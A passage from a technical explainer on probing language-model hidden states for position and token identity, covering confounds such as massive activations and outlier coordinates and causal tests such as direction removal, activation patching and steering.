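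Leaving the data unscaled also distorts dimensionality reduction. If the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates that otherwise vary independently with a variance of 1, the single spike accounts for about 96 percent of the total variance. Keeping only the main directions of variation, up to 95 percent of the variance, would therefore leave one direction, which would separate the first token from the rest and carry almost no other information.

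Spikes also make it hard to judge whether the first token has kept its identity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that hidden states with spikes point in nearly the same direction after the amplifying block, with cosine similarities close to 1. Shi and colleagues found the same for the first token of different texts in Qwen3-4B, and the similarity persisted through later layers. Qwen3-4B has no start-of-text marker, so a shared first token can't explain the similarity.

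However, cosine similarity is a poor measure of what else these vectors contain. Two vectors that share a value of 3,000 in one coordinate and have unrelated values of about 1 in the other 4,095 have a cosine similarity of 0.9995. A linear probe on the raw residual stream might still recover the token from those other coordinates.

Identity is harder for the next block to use because the block receives the normalised vector. Normalisation divides this example by about 47, which shrinks the ordinary coordinates from about 1 to 0.02. A probe on normalised states would need correspondingly larger weights for the first token than for other tokens, so one set of weights for all positions could fail there. An experimenter who finds low identity scores at the first token could fit a separate probe to first tokens, with the spiking coordinates removed, before concluding that the identity is gone.

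### Large coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

A large value can also seem more important in a probe than it is. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found coordinates that are extreme at nearly every token, unlike the isolated spikes in Llama. Coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6 percent of BERT-Base's hidden states, and coordinate 588 had the highest value in every hidden state of RoBERTa-Base.

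Luo and colleagues tested whether the outliers were related to position by training a linear classifier to predict a token's position in film-review sentences. The classifier was almost perfect in the lowest three layers and got worse towards the output. They then measured each coordinate's contribution as |w_i v_i|, the absolute value of its weight times its activation, and found that the outliers contributed most.

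This measure favours large coordinates even if they carry no information. A coordinate fixed at −10, with a weight of 0.1, adds −1 to a class score at every token, so it can't help to distinguish one position from another. In this study, such a coordinate would still have been useful to the probe, as a substitute for the bias terms that the classifier lacked. It would be better to multiply each weight by the coordinate's *standard deviation*, and better still to refit the probe without the coordinate.

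Luo and colleagues have stronger evidence from training RoBERTa with and without position vectors. The outliers appeared only in the version with position vectors. But the version without them had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the version with them, so the two differed in much more than their outliers. The result also doesn't extend to current left-to-right models, which have massive activations without any position vectors.

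### Predicting a text's properties from extreme values

A January 2025 blog post described an attempt to predict properties of a text from the size of its activations alone. The experiment used sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on ten subjects and with twelve attributes, such as "about computer science" and "in all upper case". It covered three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Pythia.

The method pooled the values from all coordinates of the residual stream, ignoring which coordinate each value came from. It used 80 percent of the sentences to estimate how often values of each size occurred for each model, layer and combination of subject and attribute. It then assigned each remaining sentence to the combination under which its values were most likely. A second version used only values in the tails of the distribution, often a few dozen out of many hundreds per layer.

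In four of the six models, using only the tails raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. Many subjects had F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.35, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing among ten equally common subjects. Japanese was easy to recognise, and Spanish and upper-case text were fairly easy. The tails-only version failed almost completely on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, and the post gives no explanation for this. The scoring rule may be the cause. It gave any layer with three or fewer tail values the same minimum score for every category, so those layers couldn't help to choose between categories.

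The post suggests that the models may use a "magnitude code", in which extreme values have specific meanings regardless of their coordinate. A simpler explanation is that each coordinate has its own typical range, so the size of an extreme value can reveal which coordinate it came from. Suppose coordinate 10 is about 40 in Japanese text, coordinate 20 is about 60 in English text, and both are otherwise small. A method given only the sizes would distinguish the languages perfectly, even though the network would be encoding language in the usual way, along different directions.

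The small advantage of the tails could also arise without a magnitude code. Most values near zero are similar across categories, so including hundreds of them in the score may add more noise than information. Upper-case and Japanese text also consist of different tokens from ordinary English text, which is enough to change the distribution of values. One test would be to standardise each coordinate over all the texts before pooling. If the predictions then fell to chance, that would mean the size of a value had mainly served to identify its coordinate. Comparing the classifier with one that receives only token counts would show how much the activations add.

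### A feature that a linear probe missed

Magnitude can carry real information that a linear probe may miss. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) presented a small network trained to detect eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mention a food. Seven of the properties were linearly represented after one of the network's layers, and contestants had to find the one that was not and explain its geometry.

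In one published solution, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the eight properties. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small MLP reached 0.987.

Texts that mention a country had activations closer to the centre. The length of the whole activation vector gave an AUROC of only 0.79, because distance mattered mainly along one axis. The same axis also encoded food, with the sign of the projection indicating food and a projection close to zero indicating a country. With invented values, −2 would mean neither, −0.3 a country only, 0.3 both, and 2 a food only. Texts with and without a country had the same average position on this axis, so no single threshold separated them. Squaring the projection gave an AUROC of 0.976.

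Unlike the January 2025 experiment, this analysis identified where the information was and which calculation recovered it. Another contestant changed the activations along a single learned coordinate and found that the network's answers flipped. But BlueDot built the network for a puzzle, so these results don't show that language models commonly store features this way. Linear probes fail similarly in random networks, where they can't read position even though the variance of the hidden state depends on it.

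### Word position and its correlated cues

Shortcuts can also involve ordinary values. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* (2023), Nanda asked whether GPT-2 Small tracks which *word* a token belongs to, as distinct from its token position. Tracking words would help the model attend to the previous word, since words vary in their number of tokens.

Each text began with the same prefix of about 19 tokens, which Nanda chose partly because early positions often behave oddly. Seven random lower-case words followed, each equally likely to be one, two or three tokens long. A logistic regression took the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token of each word and predicted the word's position among the seven. The test words came from a separate part of the dictionary.

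The probe clearly worked, although Nanda didn't record its overall accuracy. It was accurate on the first few words and much less accurate on later ones. Among tokens at the same position, its answers still favoured the correct word, so position can't have been the only cue.

But position was a strong cue, as Nanda acknowledges, because the data weren't balanced for it. The last token of the nth word is on average 2n places after the prefix. We calculate that a probe using only the token's position, and always choosing the most likely word, would be right 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. GPT-2's position vectors make the token's position available from the start.

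Nanda also points out that spaces give a cue to a word's position. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token that starts a word normally includes the space before it, so a word whose last token begins with a space has only one token. At a given token position, such a word is more likely to be a later word. For example, if the fourth token after the prefix ends a word, there is a 73 percent chance that it ends the second word. If that token also begins with a space, the chance falls to 56 percent, and the third word becomes more likely.

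A probe that used only the current token's position and whether it has a leading space would be right 61 percent of the time, without counting the preceding words. It would also favour the correct word among tokens at the same position, as the real probe did. A convincing result would therefore have to exceed 61 percent accuracy, or distinguish words among tokens that match in both position and leading space.

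*Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, a student project by Baldwin and Newkirk, repeated the experiment with ten words and extended it to ordinary sentences. On random words, their probe reached 75 percent accuracy, against 10 percent for guessing. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 for the first word to 0.48 for the ninth. They note that token position correlates with word position here too. The words came from a list of the 10,000 most common in English, many of which are single tokens. If a fifth of the words had two tokens and the rest had one, token position alone would correctly identify a word's place in the sequence at 55 percent of the words' final tokens.

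For ordinary sentences, they divided word positions into groups of roughly equal size. The table gives their accuracy in percent after layer 3.

| Model | Text | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Brown corpus | 79.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | Presidential speeches | 63.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Brown corpus | 80.3 | 62.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Presidential speeches | 70.4 | 48.6 |

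Probes on a randomly initialised network scored 20 and 10 percent, about the same as guessing. Baldwin and Newkirk take this as support for the view that GPT-2 itself creates the structure. The result does suggest that training made word position easier to read. But the hidden states of a newly initialised GPT-2 are very small, so a probe needs large weights to read them, and Baldwin and Newkirk didn't tune the probe's learning rate or its penalty on large weights. The probe on the random network may have been unable to learn weights that large.

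The projection for "start of sentence" was high at the beginnings of sentences but didn't respond to some full stops, such as those in "George R. R. Martin". It is therefore unlikely to detect punctuation alone, though it could be combining punctuation with capital letters and neighbouring words. Neither project tested whether GPT-2 uses the directions that the probes found.

### Checks for shortcuts

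Position probes need a check for the first-token spike. The experimenter can drop the start-of-text marker and the first few tokens from the probe's training and test data while leaving them in the model's input. Removing the marker from the input would change the model's behaviour and, in Mistral-7B, move the spike to another token. To exclude delimiters with massive activations as well, the experimenter can drop every token whose hidden state meets that definition. Early positions are also easier to identify for legitimate reasons, such as averaging under a causal mask, so it's worth reporting the score with and without those positions.

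A second probe should receive only the length of the hidden state. It needs to be nonlinear or divide the lengths into bins, since position may not rise steadily with length. If this probe does nearly as well as the full probe, the property may be readable from length alone. The experimenter should then repeat the full probe on normalised hidden states, which differ much less in length. A low score for the length-only probe doesn't rule out a code based on distance along a particular axis, as in the puzzle. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP is a better test for that.

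One can measure the effect of outlier coordinates by removing them from the probe's input, refitting the probe, and comparing the result with the result of removing the same number of random coordinates. The language model itself must run unchanged, because zeroing its massive activations can make its performance collapse. Removing outliers can also make measurements based on distance or cosine similarity more informative. When Luo and colleagues set outliers to zero, the average similarity between random words fell sharply, and accuracy at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences rose by about one point.

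A lower score after removing an outlier coordinate is ambiguous, because the coordinate can contain the information being probed. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) examined models fine-tuned for language tasks and classified sentences by a threshold on the coordinate with the highest variance. In GPT-2, this one coordinate performed within 3 percent of the full hidden state on most tasks. It also did nearly as well on several tasks in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but it was insufficient for most tasks in BERT and RoBERTa. If removing a coordinate lowers a position score, the experimenter should check how its values vary with position before dismissing it as an artefact.

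When cues are correlated, the data needs to be balanced. In the word-position experiment, this means using equal numbers of third and fourth words that end at the same token position, with the same share of leading spaces in each group. When there are too few examples to balance, a within-position control can estimate how much of the score comes from token position.

Finally, the experimenter should report position scores separately for each range of positions, because very different probes can have the same average. With 512 positions, a probe that identifies only the first token has an accuracy of 100 percent at position 1 and about 0.2 percent everywhere else, for an average of about 0.4 percent. A probe that is right twice as often as chance at every position has the same average, but it must use information other than the first token's activation spike.

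## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can beat every baseline and pass every check for shortcuts on a property that the network never uses. For instance, Nanda's word-position probe did not show whether GPT-2 uses the directions the probe found. To find out, an experimenter has to change something in the network or its input and predict how the output will change.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

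Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task came from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the network must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of mixed tenses. They repeated this for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

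The probes were MLPs with 200 hidden units. No word that reveals the property appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so memorising such words couldn't help. The table gives accuracy in percent for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, and guessing would give 50.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
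| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across four networks and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 points. Much of the recoverable information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison on MultiNLI, the same network's tense score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 when the initial vectors were random.

None of the networks was a transformer, and the selection was imperfect because the automatic tense labels matched an existing set only 89 percent of the time. The result also shows only that tense was unnecessary during training. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer when given a present-tense one.

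A hidden state can also contain position when the task doesn't require it. Suppose we train a transformer with additive position vectors to count the commas in a text. The answer doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, but the first hidden state, e_t + p_i, still contains the position.

### Shuffling the text

After probing their NoPos models for position, Haviv and colleagues tested whether such a model uses the information. In each of 100 texts, they picked a random position between 5 and 512, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured the model's loss on the token at that position. Shuffling raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires, because otherwise the loss should have stayed about the same.

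The shuffling test shows that the model depends on word order. But the probe decodes a token's index, and shuffling doesn't change the index of the predicting token. If 200 tokens come before the target, 200 still come before it after the shuffle.

Shuffling also changes which token comes last in the prefix, and the model makes its prediction from that token's hidden state. So even a model that predicts each word from the current word alone, and does not use position, would do far worse on shuffled text. In addition, the shuffling test used a model trained on WikiText-103, while the probe read one trained on the Pile.

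The increase is suspiciously large. If the losses are in natural-log units, as is usual, guessing uniformly over this model's 267,000 vocabulary entries would give a loss of 12.5, and guessing by word frequency would normally give a loss well below 11. A model that had only lost track of word order could still use the words to guess the topic. A loss near 11 therefore suggests that the model makes confident wrong predictions on shuffled text because it never saw such text in training.

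A better experiment would keep the text intact and change only the position signal. Let μ_i be the average hidden state at position i in some layer, over many texts. Adding μ_j − μ_i to the hidden state of a token at position i replaces its average position signal with that of position j. The experimenter can then compare shifting every token's position signal by the same amount with shifting only one token's.

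| Edit | Network ignores position | Network uses only distances | Network uses the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all tokens equally | No change | No change | Output changes |
| Move one earlier token | No change | Model treats the token as nearer or farther | Output may change |

In a NoPos model, which has no positional encodings, the experimenter would have to repeat the edit in several layers because the causal mask supplies position information again in each one. The averages also miss any signal in the length of the hidden-state vector, so if the network stores position there, the experimenter would have to rescale the vectors too.

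### Removing the probe's directions

If a network uses what a linear probe reads, removing it should hurt. With a probe direction w of length 1, the simplest removal is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

which sets the hidden state's component along w to zero and leaves everything else alone. Researchers often read a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

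In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang shows that removing the direction a probe reads doesn't establish whether the network uses the property, because the property usually survives the removal. Suppose a network stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second.

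Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. The networks learned to track whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even (parity), the arrangement of three objects after a series of swaps, or the nesting depth of brackets. When Jiang removed one direction, a newly fitted probe was within 0.02 of the original probe accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, removing the direction still reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third.

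*Amnesic Probing* had already used a more thorough removal. The experimenter fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The network is then run with all these directions removed. Removing many directions is harmful in itself, so the experimenter also runs the network with an equal number of random directions removed, for comparison. The table gives Jiang's results for the transformers, whose hidden states have 128 coordinates. The last four columns show the percentage of the model's above-chance accuracy lost through the removal.

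| Task | Chance accuracy | New probe after full removal | 32 probe directions | 32 random | About 100 probe directions | About 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.50 | 0.66 | 52 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Three objects | 0.17 | 0.19 | 49 | 0 | 97 | 4 |
| Bracket depth | 0.09 | 0.31 | 83 | 4 | 93 | 59 |

Removing a single direction had reduced performance on parity and the three-object task by at most 4.9 percent in any architecture. Jiang therefore concludes that the networks rely on representations that had looked inert for most of their performance. The clearest case is the transformer tracking three objects, where the removal reduced the probe's accuracy almost to chance and removing random directions did little damage. For brackets, only the comparison at 32 directions is informative, because removing 100 of 128 coordinates at random is also destructive.

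Other results are harder to interpret. In the LSTMs trained on parity, removing the directions eliminated 97 percent of their above-chance accuracy, yet a new probe still scored 0.86 against a chance level of 0.50. By Jiang's standard, this drop can't show that the networks needed the information, because most of it was still linearly readable. It does show that they depended on those particular directions, since removing random ones didn't reduce accuracy. In one Mamba run, by contrast, removing 23 directions lowered the probe's score to 0.51 without reducing performance, so that network didn't need the linearly readable copy at that layer.

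Several details of the procedure can also change the answer:

- **Scaling.** When the experimenter standardises the coordinates before fitting a probe, converting its direction back gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, the parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it cost 0.02 percent. Removing 256 directions cost 89 percent.
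- **The choice of layer.** In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.
- **The vector itself.** The experimenter must edit the same vector that the probe read. Some software returns the last hidden state after a final normalisation, while an edit to the layer's output acts before it.

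Ruscio and colleagues removed Llama's best position direction and found little effect on attention. The same caution applies to this result, because without refitting a probe we can't tell how much position information remained.

Position is a reasonable candidate for fuller removal because the average hidden states for different positions often differ mostly along a few dimensions, but token identity is not. A linear classifier over 50,000 tokens has 50,000 rows of weights, which normally span all 768 dimensions of a hidden state. Removing every direction that distinguishes tokens would therefore leave nothing, as would removing 768 random directions, so comparing the two cannot show whether the network uses token identity. Replacing one token's information with another's is a better test.

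### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another that should give a different answer. On parity, patching near the end of Jiang's fine-tuned 24-layer Mamba model recovered 97.5 percent of the difference between the two answers. The patched state was therefore almost sufficient to determine the answer, although removing any single direction there had almost no effect.

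A whole hidden state contains the token's identity, its position and whatever the layers have added from the context. If we copy the state of "the" at position 500 into a text at position 5, a change in the output could come from any of these. Copying only the component along the directions associated with position isolates the cause better. Even then, the edit can change the output through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, according to a finding by Makelov and colleagues that Jiang cites.

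Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state. Its best-known success is in Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In an earlier study, only nonlinear probes could recover the colour of each square. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. The linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 percent, while a linear probe on a network with random weights scored at most 37 percent.

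The black/white and mine/yours labels contain the same information, given the move number. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones. But a linear probe can't work out the colour by combining ownership with the parity of the move number, because neither predicts the colour alone. A study that probed only for black and white would have underestimated what a linear probe can read. Similarly, a network might represent the distance between two tokens, or a token's place in its sentence, more simply than its absolute index.

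To test use, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the hidden states:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the direction and α sets the size of the push. If the model now treats the square as having changed hands, the legal moves should change in a way that follows from the rules. For 1,000 positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. With it, they contained 0.10.

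An edit that makes the model predict the legal moves of one specific other board is much stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would be very unlikely to have that effect. It shows that the direction can control the output, but the model may also have other sources of information about the board. In the second half of a game, the model often finds the correct legal moves before the layer where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then. The same edit still worked in such positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

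Good probe scores don't guarantee such success, and Li and Subramani found only weak steering despite high probe accuracy in language models.

### How GPT-2 uses its position vectors

In GPT-2's first layer, we can see what position contributes to attention without editing anything. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, substitute the sum of token embedding and position vector into the formula for the attention score and multiply it out. Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, W the product of a head's query and key matrices, and σ_i the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides. Then, before the usual division by √d_h,

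s_ij = (e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + p_i W e_j + e_i W p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b · e_j + b · p_j) / σ_j

The vector b comes from the constant term in the queries. The formula omits terms that are the same for every j, since they cancel in the softmax.

Two of the six terms depend only on position, apart from the scaling. The last term, b · p_j / σ_j, rises steadily with j. Because the causal mask hides later tokens, this term is always highest for the most recent ones. The other position term, p_i W p_j, rises and falls in waves but is also high near position i. Together they concentrate attention on nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues closely examined two heads on ordinary text, and one had this predicted pattern at position 500. The second head mostly attended to the current token, because its token-to-token term ranged from −47 to 127 and outweighed the position terms.

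They also recomputed the attention weights with each term left out. The mixed terms, p_i W e_j and e_i W p_j, mattered least. So GPT-2's first layer uses its position vectors, at least in determining where its heads attend. The analysis doesn't measure the effect on next-token prediction, and it applies only to the first layer of a model with additive position vectors.

A head can depend on vectors that encode the absolute index without the index itself having any effect. Suppose b · p_j / σ_j is approximately α + βj. If we shift every token by c places, each score rises by the same amount, βc, and the softmax cancels it, so position affects the head only through which tokens are more recent.

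An experimenter can test whether GPT-2 uses absolute position by numbering the tokens from 101 instead of 1 and leaving the text unchanged. If GPT-2 used position only for distances, and its position vectors were regular enough, its predictions should barely change. But Kamoda and colleagues found that the first position vector has exceptionally high variance, which sends extra attention to the first token, and that the last vector has exceptionally low variance. Shifting every index removes the first vector from the input, so performance might drop for that reason even if GPT-2 otherwise uses only distances. Keeping the first token at its usual index and shifting only the rest would avoid this problem, as long as no token is given the last index.

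Shifting every position index by the same amount can't show whether a RoPE or ALiBi model uses absolute position. The shift leaves every attention score the same, so the output can't change, apart from rounding, even though the causal mask gives these models absolute position information. Shifting only the indices in the second half of the text would still test whether such a model responds to distance, because it widens the gap between the halves.

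### Previous-token heads

GPT-2 Small also has heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. An informal study, published as a blog post, tested how these heads locate that token by replacing each run of ten consecutive position vectors with their average. The model's output hardly changed, and the main previous-token heads still attended to the right token. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

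These heads may still need precise positions, because by the time they act, earlier layers have added position information that comes from the causal mask. To isolate the combined signal, the study ran GPT-2 on a single token repeated 1,024 times, took the hidden states at a given layer, and subtracted their mean. The resulting vectors again formed a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original vectors but with a different shape. Averaging this combined signal in groups of ten, just before a previous-token head in the third layer, severely disrupted the head.

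The head's attention scores suggest how it works. They rise with position, like the last term in the decomposition, but the head gives a lower score to tokens that match the current one. Suppose the query is at position 10, so the causal mask excludes later positions, and the scores for positions 7 to 10 would be 7, 8, 9 and 10 without this penalty. If the penalty is 3 points, the current token's score falls to 7 and position 9 has the highest score. This penalty also explains why the head has trouble when a token occurs twice in a row, since the preceding token then loses 3 points as well.

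The same averaging at the fifth layer barely affected a more precise head there. This head appears to combine what the earlier previous-token heads have written into the residual stream. When the study blocked every fifth token from attending to the token before it in the first four layers, the head failed at those tokens, even though GPT-2's position vectors were intact.

The edits target position more directly than shuffling does, and the heads fail where the explanation predicts. But the evidence is mostly attention patterns on example texts, so it doesn't show how often the explanation holds.

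### Token identity in word-building and copying

The same decomposition shows one use of token identity. The term e_i W e_j depends on which two tokens the head compares. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". When "iens" was the current token, the two tokens in the vocabulary that scored highest for one head were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores distinguished pairs that occur together in text from other pairs with an average AUROC of 0.88. Kamoda and colleagues interpret this as an early step in joining the pieces of words. Their interpretation fits the finding by Feucht and colleagues that the separate pieces become hard to read at the end of a word.

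Copying requires token identity to last into later layers. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. If "ninja turtle" has appeared once and "ninja" appears again, the head attends to "turtle". For this to work, the hidden state at "turtle" must contain the identity of the preceding token, "ninja", which previous-token heads supply.

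The study of GPT-2's previous-token heads tested this on a prompt where the model predicted "turtle" with 99 percent probability. It changed the attention of the fifth-layer head so that the head wrote the information that the preceding token was "ninja" to the hidden state at "pirate" instead of the one at "turtle", and it doubled the head's output. GPT-2 then predicted "pirate" with 65 percent probability and "turtle" with 26 percent.

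The prediction changed to the one word the copying explanation implies. But this was a single prompt, and without the doubling the probabilities hardly changed. The study suggests that other previous-token heads still supplied the correct information, which the edited head had to outweigh. The result also does not show that the induction head reads identity along the directions a probe would find. To test that, one could take the hidden state at the second "ninja" and replace the average for "ninja" with the average for another word in the prompt. If GPT-2 then continued with whatever had followed that other word, it would be using token identity in this form at this depth.

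### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most complete test of a positional quantity in a large language model concerns line breaks in fixed-width text. To predict a break, the model must compare the line's character count with the width and determine whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

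A linear regression on the residual stream after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. The average hidden states for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance among them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the regression's success therefore doesn't mean the model represents the count along a single line. A regression can succeed by finding one direction along which the curve mostly rises, while the network also uses the other dimensions.

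They then set these dimensions to zero in one early layer, which caused a large increase in loss only where the next token was a line break. This selectivity matters because general damage would also have made ordinary words harder to predict. As a control, they removed an equal number of random dimensions.

The other test replaced the count. In a text wrapped at 50 characters, the current line had reached 42. For a series of other counts c, they edited the hidden state a as follows:

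a′ = a − μ_42 + μ_c

where each μ is the average hidden state for that count. They made the edit in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count six characters lower so that the two stayed consistent. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, and it was enough to make it within the six dimensions.

If the model uses the count, then at 42 characters it should break the line before a word that takes up nine characters with its space, since the word would bring the line to 51. If the edit lowers the count to 40, the word would fit by that count, so the model should keep it on the line. The experimenter can thus predict the direction of the change and roughly where it should occur.

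Gurnee and colleagues also explain how the network compares the character count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the character count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width at a particular offset. A head's attention score is then high when the difference between the count and the width falls within a certain range, and several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

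This is good evidence of use, though the replacement test covers one prompt in one closed model. The quantity tested is a character count that restarts at each line, so the test doesn't show whether the model uses a token's index in the whole text. The evidence of use is weaker for the open models that Sinii and Balagansky studied, since they describe their layer-by-layer probe results as correlational.

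Gurnee and colleagues had earlier tried probing and patching without first examining the network's features, and made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

### When an edit damages the network

An edit can create a hidden state that never occurs in ordinary use, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the property. Setting a component to zero is particularly risky. If its value is normally between 48 and 52, zero is far outside that range, and the layers above may respond unpredictably. In an extreme example, setting the massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero ruins the model's accuracy, but replacing them with their averages does no harm. An experimenter who tried only zeros might wrongly conclude that the model uses information from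 variations in these values.

Replacing a component of the hidden state with its average, or with its value from another real input, keeps that component within its usual range, but the combination of components may still be unusual. For example, a token's hidden state can carry the identity of one word and the signal for a distant position in the text, while the rest of it reflects the original context.

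Removing random directions is a useful control but often too mild, because the probe's direction may account for much more of the hidden state's variation, so removing it moves the state further. Jiang therefore also removed random directions that matched the variance of the probe's direction to within 20 percent. This reduced above-chance performance by at most 0.4 percent in all 32 cases. In those networks, the amount of variance removed doesn't explain the damage caused by removing the probe's direction.

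Testing a specific prediction is an even better safeguard. The earlier Othello-GPT study edited the model's internal representation of the board into arrangements that no legal game could produce, so the hidden states were certainly unusual. The model still predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. General damage to the model's processing can't explain this result, though it could easily explain the rise in loss on shuffled text.

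### When redundancy hides use

An edit that has no effect may have missed a second copy of the information. This happened when averaging GPT-2's position vectors left its previous-token heads intact. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, or that the network may partly repair its computation after an edit, as other researchers have observed in language models.

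Refitting the probe detects copies that remain at the edited layer. In a causal transformer, the experimenter should also refit it at later layers, because the next attention block can rebuild position from the mask. Identity can return too, because if the experimenter removes it from one token's hidden state halfway through the network, attention in an earlier layer may already have copied it to later tokens.

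Removing all the copies at once is harder in larger models. In Jiang's pretrained models, removing up to 256 directions brought the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On parity, the removal still reduced the Pythia model's above-chance accuracy by 71 percent, compared with 2 percent for random directions, but the figure varied widely between runs. Even when every linear probe fails, a nonlinear copy may remain. New probes, including a nonlinear one, must therefore fail at the edited layer and every later one before a removal with no effect is convincing evidence that the network does not use the information.
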